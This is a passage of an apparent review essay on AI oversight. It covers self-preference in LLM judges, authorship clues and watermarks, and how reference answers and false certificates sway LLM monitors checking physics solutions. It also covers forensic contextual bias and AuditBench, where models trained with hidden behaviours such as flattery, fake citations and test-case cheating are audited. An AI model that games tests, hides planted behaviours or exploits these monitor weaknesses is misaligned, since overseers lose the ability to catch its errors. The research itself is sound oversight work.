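The researchers then estimated how much higher judges scored their own selections after allowing for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 hardly distinguished between selections, placing at least 81% of their scores for each criterion on two neighbouring values. Without those two judges, the estimate fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

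That result depends partly on dropping two judges. In a second analysis, the researchers kept all ten and let the degree of self-preference vary by judge. The average stayed at 0.18, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, so self-preference was no longer statistically significant, though a moderate amount remained possible. The judges also differed widely from one another, so even an average near zero would not mean that any particular judge scores its rivals' answers fairly.

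The selections contained no prose by the models, and self-preference may return when the judges read ordinary writing. In a second study, Popov had the same three judges score 90 texts written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He allowed for each judge's severity and each writer's general quality. Even under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower.

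For GPT and Gemini, these differences were larger than the effect of the label. GPT scored its own family's texts only 0.02 higher when the filename named that family instead of a rival, and Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.16 higher. The preference therefore came mostly from something in the writing.

These judges may have recognised their own family's work. Alternatively, a model trained to write in a certain way may also prefer text written that way, whoever the author is. Better blinding would help only with recognition, because a style preference doesn't depend on identifying the author. An evaluator can reduce the effect of style preference by choosing judges from other model families. Recognition, style preference or a difference in quality could each also explain the finding in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that most of judges' preference for their own answers remained after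 the names were removed.

### Recognisable styles

Chatbots' answers contain strong clues to which model wrote them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

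Some clues were in the choice of words. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude often began with phrases such as "according to the text". A classifier still identified the right model 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words of every answer. A classifier given only the formatting, such as headings and bold type, was right 73.1% of the time.

Rewriting the answers left many of the clues to authorship in place. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers and then trained a new classifier on the paraphrases. It reached about 91% accuracy, and one trained on Chinese translations did about as well. Summarizing the answers reduced accuracy to 58%, but summaries also remove much of what a judge is supposed to assess. An evaluation that reformats answers and strips out telltale phrases will therefore hide some clues to authorship,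 but probably not all.

Even the selections in the study by Chae and colleagues gave some indication of which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It correctly identified every selection by GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, but only three of the 30 by Mistral Large 3.

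A text can contain clues to its author without a judge noticing them. Sun's classifier was trained on thousands of labelled answers from each chatbot, whereas a judge usually sees one or two answers and has a different task. The judges in Chae's blind experiment showed no clear favouritism despite the patterns in the selections, perhaps because the patterns were too faint to notice. A judge can also notice a clue without letting it affect the verdict. The 97.1% figure therefore shows how much information about authorship remains in a text, not how often anonymised comparisons fail.

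Human voters may learn to recognise chatbots over time, because Arena reveals the names after every vote and regular visitors get practice matching styles to names. Arena's ratings adjust for some features of style. This can offset voters' taste for a particular kind of answer, but it cannot stop them from recognising a chatbot and voting on its reputation.

### Watermarks and other marks of origin

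Stylistic clues are a by-product of training, but companies now also deliberately mark AI-generated text to show its origin. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market.

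Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply. The code generally requires images, audio and video to carry both an invisible watermark and signed metadata (information attached to the file). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

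A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several plausible ones. A text watermark slightly changes these choices according to a hidden pattern. A matching detector can find the pattern in a long enough passage, but not in a single word. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reported in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID, the system Google already uses to mark most of its AI-generated text. OpenAI had said it planned to mark text too, but had not explained how or when.

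A reader without a detector cannot see the watermark, so the watermark alone should not reveal to a human voter which model wrote an answer. The code allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results can mislead. But those experts include independent researchers, who also run evaluations of AI models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists independent researchers among the groups that can already apply to use its detector.

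None of the label experiments described above gave a judge the result from a watermark detector, so the effect on verdicts can only be inferred. A positive result from Anthropic's detector would tell a judge that an answer had probably passed through Claude. That is close to the label "Claude", which changed votes so much in the study by Saraf and colleagues. If the judge were itself a Claude model, the result would also resemble the label "your own selection". Judges that can detect watermarks will therefore most likely show the same biases as judges that see model names.

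If some companies mark their text and others do not, a judge with the right detector will recognise the marked answers and remain unsure about the rest, so any bias would affect some competitors more than others. Under the code, companies must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people can check a text without trying each company's detector in turn. That will help a newspaper trace a suspicious document, but it will also make it easier for a judge to learn which company's model produced an answer.

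A watermark can also suggest the wrong author. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate her own draft may get a marked document. A judge who treats the mark as proof of authorship would then be relying on a false label, and in Chae's experiment false labels changed scores as much as true ones. In Popov's second study, all three judges scored texts between 0.11 and 0.13 points lower under the names of AI models than under human names. If a watermark has a similar effect, the press officer's text would score lower because she used Claude to tidy or translate it.

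General AI-text detectors rely on words and sentence structures typical of AI writing instead of a deliberate mark, and they make more mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. These detectors usually indicate only whether a text seems to come from an AI model, which doesn't help a judge tell two chatbots apart. In a comparison between human and AI writers, however, a detector would indicate which answer came from the AI, sometimes wrongly, when the blinding was meant to hide this from the judge.

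Whether an overseer should see a mark of origin depends on her task. Popov notes that leading economics journals began in 2026 to use Refine.ink, an AI tool that checks the technical quality of papers before publication. An editor who enforces a rule against AI-written papers needs to know whether a submission carries a watermark. She can run the watermark test separately and withhold the result from the tool, which doesn't need it to check the paper's reasoning. But she can't remove the watermark as easily as a filename, because it is in the paper's wording. The tool therefore stays blind to the watermark only if it has no access to the detector and can't recognize the pattern without one.

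## Showing the evaluator the correct answer or the background of the case

Hiding a model's name from a judge removes little useful information, because the name has little to do with whether an answer is right. Hiding the correct answer to a question or the background of a criminal case is harder to justify, because both can be true and relevant. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal overseer would do at least as well with them as without them. But an overseer who knows the answer can reach a verdict by comparing conclusions instead of checking the work, so her score may improve without her getting any better at checking.

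### Checking physics solutions with the answer in hand

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reference answer helps LLM monitors check reasoning. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions. All the errors were the models' own.

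The researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were right and free of errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Those 24 matter most for oversight because checking the answer would not reveal the error. The same problem can arise when a model games a test or quietly sabotages a task but still produces an acceptable result.

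Eight monitors, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for errors under four main conditions:

- Blind: the monitor saw the question and the solution.
- Hint: it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that nobody had verified it.
- Certified: it saw the reference answer with an assurance that it was correct, and a warning that faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer.
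- Revise: it gave a blind verdict, then saw the certified answer and could change its mind.

The table shows the monitors' average balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.5) and the share of the 107 faulty solutions in which they named the exact step of the first error.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Hint | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | 0.796 | 37.9% |
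| Revise | 0.783 | 41.8% |

Giving the monitors the certified answer more than doubled their margin over guessing. But a program that compared each final answer with the certified one, without reading the reasoning, would do better. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers, none of the 24 with hidden errors, and none of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

Most of the monitors' improvement came from solutions with wrong final answers, which a program could also catch by comparing them with the correct answer. On these solutions, certification raised recall, the share of faulty solutions that monitors flagged, by 0.299. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.196 to 0.030. It fell for six monitors, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for one. The interval includes zero, so the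 experiment doesn't establish that certification made monitors worse at finding these errors, but it gives no sign that certification helped.

Certification also reduced false alarms. Monitors did not flag 76% of the sound solutions, up from 66%, but they could have done this by noticing that the solutions' answers matched the correct ones. Among solutions with correct answers, where a match cannot distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

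A reference answer can make a weak monitor look like a strong one. Without a reference answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528 and Fable 5 had 0.844. When given certified answers, they flagged 96% and 99% of the solutions with wrong answers, respectively. A developer who tested both monitors mainly on such solutions would see almost no difference between them.

The reference answer helped monitors find errors as well as suspect them. They located the first error more often, even after the researchers accounted for lucky hits from flagging more solutions. But they also blamed a step after the first error more often, in 35% of faulty solutions instead of 21%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, although the experiment cannot confirm this.

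### False certificates

Solutions with right answers may differ in other ways from those with wrong answers, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment with seven of the monitors in which each solution stayed the same and only the certified answer changed. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented the solution's own answer as the known correct one.

With the false certificate, the share of these solutions that monitors flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate and 0.389 lower than with no certificate, so a false certificate was much worse than none. In 177 cases, a monitor without a certificate had named exactly the right step. Monitors then passed only two of these solutions when shown the true answer, but 98 when shown the false one.

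The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and, for each, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. It had probably looked for a mistake because the answers disagreed, but a reader of its report would think it had found a specific error in the physics.

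Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to false certificates. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions without a certificate, but only 19% when it saw a false certificate that matched the solution's wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it can be reasonable to rely on an answer described as correct. In their collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with correct final answers did. An ideal monitor would become less suspicious when a solution's final answer matched the one it was given. But it would drop a specific finding less readily, because a false equation is false whatever the final answer is. The figures also show why scores obtained with certified answers are a poor measure of how well a monitor checks reasoning.

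Reference answers can be wrong even when nobody has planted an error. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the official reference answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. They corrected these answers before using them, which affected 14 of the 79 questions in the study. An evaluator who trusted the original answers would sometimes have marked a model correct for making the same mistake as the reference answer.

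The study's finding on hidden errors is less secure than its other main finding. It is based on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The people and models that labelled the solutions could see the reference answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions with correct answers, as the monitors may have.

Most of the hidden errors were also minor. Eight were in steps that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. It correctly answered "down", but wrongly reasoned that this was because the sound's amplitude falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

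The false-certificate experiment is stronger because it compared verdicts on the same solutions. It also depends mainly on which final answers were right, and the physicists and the AI debate agreed on that 96% of the time. The errors in both experiments were ordinary physics mistakes, so neither experiment measures how well monitors would detect deliberate deception.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a monitor include a blind condition and report results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. They also suggest changing only the certified answer. If the verdict then changes, the test is partly measuring how much the monitor relies on the answer it was given.

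### Case background in forensic science

Forensic examiners face the same difficulty when they learn about a case before they examine the evidence. Researchers call it *contextual bias* when outside information changes how an examiner interprets the evidence. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror has run many of the best-known experiments on this bias.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint experts, who had agreed to be tested at an unknown time in the following year. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The colleague said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and the experts were told to ignore this background. Only one expert called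 the prints a match again. Three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

David Charlton, one of the researchers, ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he had been certain that examiners would stand by their decisions, contrary to what the research found, and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

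One could object that five people are too few and that the Madrid story was too unusual. Slides on the National Academies website list both objections and cite a second experiment in response, from Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six examiners repeated 48 comparisons from their real cases, some with more ordinary background information, such as a confession. They changed six of their decisions, though two of the examiners changed none. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that 17% of the judgements made after an examiner had learned of a confession or an alibi differed from the earlier ones.

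Ordinary background information had a much smaller effect than the Madrid story. Bias may not explain some of the reversals, because examiners also change their decisions when nobody has given them misleading information, as *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes. But the case for contextual bias no longer depends on these two small experiments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which examiners were influenced by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

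A more serious objection to hiding background information from forensic examiners is that the information makes their decisions more accurate, which *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes as a persistent counterargument. A suspect who has confessed is more likely to have left the print, so an examiner who knows of the confession may well be right more often. In reply, the article cites a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker similarities as a match.

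Telling a fingerprint examiner about a suspect's confession can mislead the court even if she reasons correctly and reports honestly, because the court may count the confession twice. In a made-up case, a court starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a suspect is guilty. A guilty suspect is ten times as likely to confess as an innocent one, and the fingerprint evidence is five times as likely if he is guilty. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become (1 × 10 × 5) to 20, a probability of about 71%. But if the examiner takes the confession into account, she reports that her findings are fifty times as likely if he is guilty. The court has also heard the confession, so it calculates odds of (1 × 10 × 50) to 20, a probability of about 96%.

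The objection has more force when an overseer's job is to combine all the evidence. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people involved in investigating deaths the same autopsy photographs from four deaths, each caused by a single gunshot. Some participants also received a written history and scene photographs that suggested suicide, and others received versions that suggested homicide. With the suicide background, participants reached 153 verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide background, they reached 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

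These verdicts do not show that the participants made mistakes. In the suicide version of one case, a woman sheltered behind a car, out of sight of the police, and then a single shot was heard. In the homicide version, officers opened fire as she raised her gun. Photographs of a wound may not distinguish between these events, so a sensible investigator would rely on the account of what happened. But the account may be wrong, and an investigator who relies on it heavily is unlikely to notice.

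### Recording a judgement before seeing the rest

*Linear sequential unmasking* is a way to use background information without letting it shape the first reading of the evidence. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, proposed a version for DNA analysis, and *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) set out the fuller procedure. An examiner first studies only the trace from the crime scene, then records what she sees and how confident she is. She receives the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile only after recording this. She may then revise her analysis within limits, but she must document each change.

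The order matters because the suspect's data can influence what an examiner finds in an unclear trace. An examiner who begins with a suspect's clean fingerprint, for example, may start to see its features in a smudge and then count them as evidence of a match. An official inquiry found this circular reasoning in the Madrid case, in which the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to Dror's *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear procedure, at least partly in response.

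An expanded version of the method covers other relevant information. Examiners start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

In Yeadon's revise condition, each monitor also gave a blind verdict before it saw the certified answer. Monitors located more first errors this way than in any other condition, but their verdicts still moved heavily towards agreement with the answer. Among the faulty solutions they had passed while blind, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers but only 18% of those with right answers.

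Monitors that saw the reference answer also withdrew correct flags. Some monitors change their verdicts whenever they are asked to reconsider, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which monitors withdrew flags without seeing the answer. Seeing it led monitors to withdraw an additional 41% of their flags on sound solutions, which was an improvement, but also an additional 19% of their flags on solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning.

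The gunshot study by Dror and colleagues suggests the same. Half of the groups gave a verdict on the photographs before they saw the background, and the other half gave a verdict on the background before they saw the photographs. Verdicts shifted by 45% on average when the background came second, compared with 16% when the photographs came second. These rates come from changes in the totals for each verdict, so opposite changes by two people would cancel out. Depending on the case and group, between 35% and 56% of participants gave no verdict. Still, writing down a first judgement clearly did not stop people from abandoning it.

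Recording the first judgement is useful mainly because a reviewer can compare it with the second. If a monitor reports an error in step 4, sees the reference answer and then reports no error, the reviewer can read step 4. If the monitor had received the answer at the start, the reviewer would have had no sign that step 4 needed checking. The forensic procedure also restricts the changes an examiner can make, whereas Yeadon's monitors could make any change. The experiment therefore cannot show whether such limits would have preserved the correct findings.

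A monitor can do its job without seeing the reference answer, but a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print, because her task is to compare it with the print from the crime scene. When CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, announced a worksheet for the expanded method, there was still little evidence of how well the method worked in practice, and the developers were still looking for laboratories to take part in the first tests.

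### When the judge needs the source

An example from Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho shows why their judges did so much better with the source material than without it. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once the judge saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of prices per square foot.

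The reply was fluent and cautious, so even a brilliant judge could not have found the mistake without the passages. In a physics solution, by contrast, a capable monitor can find a false equation by reading the reasoning.

Uninformed judges can also do damage when a system acts on their feedback. In a test of how well models follow instructions, the models' first responses met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen neither the instructions nor the requirements, the figure fell to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise but gave no feedback, it rose from 84% to 87%. Few real judges know so little, but the feedback did nearly as much harm when the judge saw the user's request with the specific requirements removed.

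A judge should not always receive every relevant document. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for false sentences in news summaries, with or without the original article and a correct, human-written reference summary.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
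| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Adding the reference summary removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the article, even though the summary was correct and the judge still had the article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a judge that compares them may report a true sentence as an error because the other summary doesn't include that fact. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article, but they did not test this.

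On questions with a single right answer, though, a reference answer made the judge more accurate. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and the proposed answer, 0.852 when it also saw the relevant background facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of those facts. Adding the reference answer to the background facts also raised accuracy, by about 0.05. Part of this advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can compare the two. That comparison is a legitimate way to decide whether an answer is correct. Yeadon's monitors had to judge the reasoning, which they could not do by comparing answers.

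The finding about news summaries comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although two repeat runs gave nearly the same result. The researchers also used a small language model to decide whether the judge's complaints matched the errors human annotators had marked, and no person checked those decisions. The benefit of seeing the source is better established, because the comparison across three judges used human labels directly.

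### Human evaluators who have seen the model's answer

People who check an AI model's work usually see its answer before they start. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people then try to verify that answer. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

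Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, along with a statement that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a second estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and then gave a third estimate. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

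The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so they weren't just accepting its answers. But participants who received suggestions chose the right option 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always agreed with it would have done about as well without any research.

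Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. One reported finding no information that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. These participants were non-experts researching specialised subjects in limited time. Experts who later reviewed the questions that GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

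The main study cannot show how much of this was due to seeing the model's answer, because every participant saw it. A group that did the same research without the answer might have become just as confident in wrong conclusions. The participants' explanations suggest that the answer mattered, but not how much. The study also used an old model, and its participants had no relevant training, so expert reviewers might do better.

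Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This would raise the team's score, since the person and the model know different things, but it would not help anyone catch the model's mistakes. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove participants used this strategy.

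### Evidence about the item and a verdict on it

These experiments support a distinction between evidence about the item under review and someone else's verdict on it. A news article is evidence about a summary because a judge can check each sentence against it. A certified answer to a physics problem is a verdict, and a monitor can't use it to check the individual steps of the reasoning. An overseer who trusts the verdict can skip the checking that evidence would still require.

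A verdict can persuade people even if it contains no information. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared photographs of faces alongside similarity scores that supposedly came from facial recognition software. The scores were random, but they still influenced which faces people thought matched.

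However, the evidence has to concern the right item. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the correct one. Genuine evidence can also do harm. An examiner needs a suspect's fingerprint to make a comparison, but seeing it first can distort her reading of a smudge.

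The same document can also be evidence for one task and a ready-made conclusion for another. A reference answer is the right standard for marking a final answer, but it lets someone checking the reasoning skip that work. A jury can treat a confession as evidence of guilt, but the confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints share the same ridges. An explanation from the model under review is harder to classify because it may contain both facts that the overseer can check and an argument that steers her toward a particular conclusion.

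## Explanations and interpretability output as evidence for a judge

A judge may receive an answer along with an explanation of how it was produced. The explanation might be the formula behind a program's estimate, a chatbot's justification of its reply, or an interpretability tool's description of the computations inside a model. In experiments, such explanations have often made no difference to how well judges spot mistakes, and have sometimes made mistakes harder to spot, even though they should help by exposing faulty reasoning that gives the judge a reason to distrust the answer.

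### Explanations shown to people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions. Half of them also saw the model's formula, which multiplied either two or eight facts, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, by fixed amounts.

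The last two of the twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who saw only the prediction. Yet the formula showed that the model added a fixed sum for each bathroom, so it would probably overvalue a small apartment with several. People who saw the formula that used only two facts about each apartment found it easier to guess what the model would predict, so they had understood it.

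Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. They judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing only the recommendation and confidence. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

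Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, and an explanation raises the chance that a person accepts its answer by *d*, whether or not the answer is right. Her accuracy then changes by

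*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*

If *p* is 0.87 and *d* is 0.10, her accuracy rises by 7.4 percentage points, but the share of the AI's mistakes that she catches falls by 10 points. The 87% is the AI's accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews in one of the earlier studies. People scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, so the AI would have done better without them. An overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, so a rise in the team's accuracy can hide worse oversight.

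The growing confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers that Recchia and colleagues found fits this pattern, though everyone in their experiment saw an explanation.

### AuditBench

Someone who audits an AI model often doesn't know what to look for, so a tool might help by suggesting where to start. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it.

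An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
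| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the target's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's internal computations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools gave the agent many more samples of the model's behaviour rather than an explanation of what was happening inside it. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

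Tools that read or altered the model's internal computations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One target was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in only one of 16 investigations by chatting, but in eight of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features and labels each one. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy.

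Tools that produced accurate evidence did not always help the agent. Sometimes the agent ignored them. In two thirds of the investigations where it could choose a passage for the target to continue, it never did so. Sometimes the evidence took the place of better work. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without the summaries, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for agents with no extra tool.

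At other times, the agents looked at the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

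Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may make better use of the tools. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy for interpretability tools to detect, because such narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before they produce new words. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The first writes a description *z* of an activation *h*. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers, producing R(*z*). Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error:

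error = E[ ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖² ]

This formula does not reward the first model for describing things truthfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. For example, the first model could always write "copyright" when it should write "trademark", and the reverse, and the second model could swap the words back. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but the description would mislead anyone who read it. In practice, the first model starts from ordinary English summaries, which keeps its descriptions readable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes.

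The researchers found many false details in the tool's descriptions. For a passage about Korean history, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than a specific detail, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check any conclusion by another method.

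Used this way, the tool can help an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden motive to exploit errors it knew about in the systems that score AI answers. Agents with the autoencoder identified this motive more often than agents without it, and could do so without access to the model's training data. The autoencoder gave no benefit to agents that could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, and was "almost a distraction" for them. Those documents described the scoring errors, so a simple search found them almost immediately.

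### Judging from the autoencoder's text

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested how well a judge could tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones by reading an autoencoder's descriptions. The test used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, two small open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of things such as its topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims. An LLM judge read either the autoencoder's description or the transcript, then had to pick the true account.

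The judge's score was the share of false versions that it ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half. A judge can sometimes guess the true account from the wording alone, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the part of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

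With the autoencoder's description of Qwen's activations, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12% of the possible gain over the floor. With the transcript, it scored 0.999 against a floor of 0.603, or 99.7% of the possible gain. For Gemma, the autoencoder's description gave about 25%. The judge scored 0.857 when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the descriptions conveyed the general subject. They mostly lacked the detail that separated a true account from a similar false one.

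The transcript scored nearly perfectly partly because Denamganaï kept only false versions that a model reading the transcript could reject. An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an autoencoder to find out what the conversation was about. The autoencoder would be more useful for questions that the transcript cannot settle, and Denamganaï also tested one of these.

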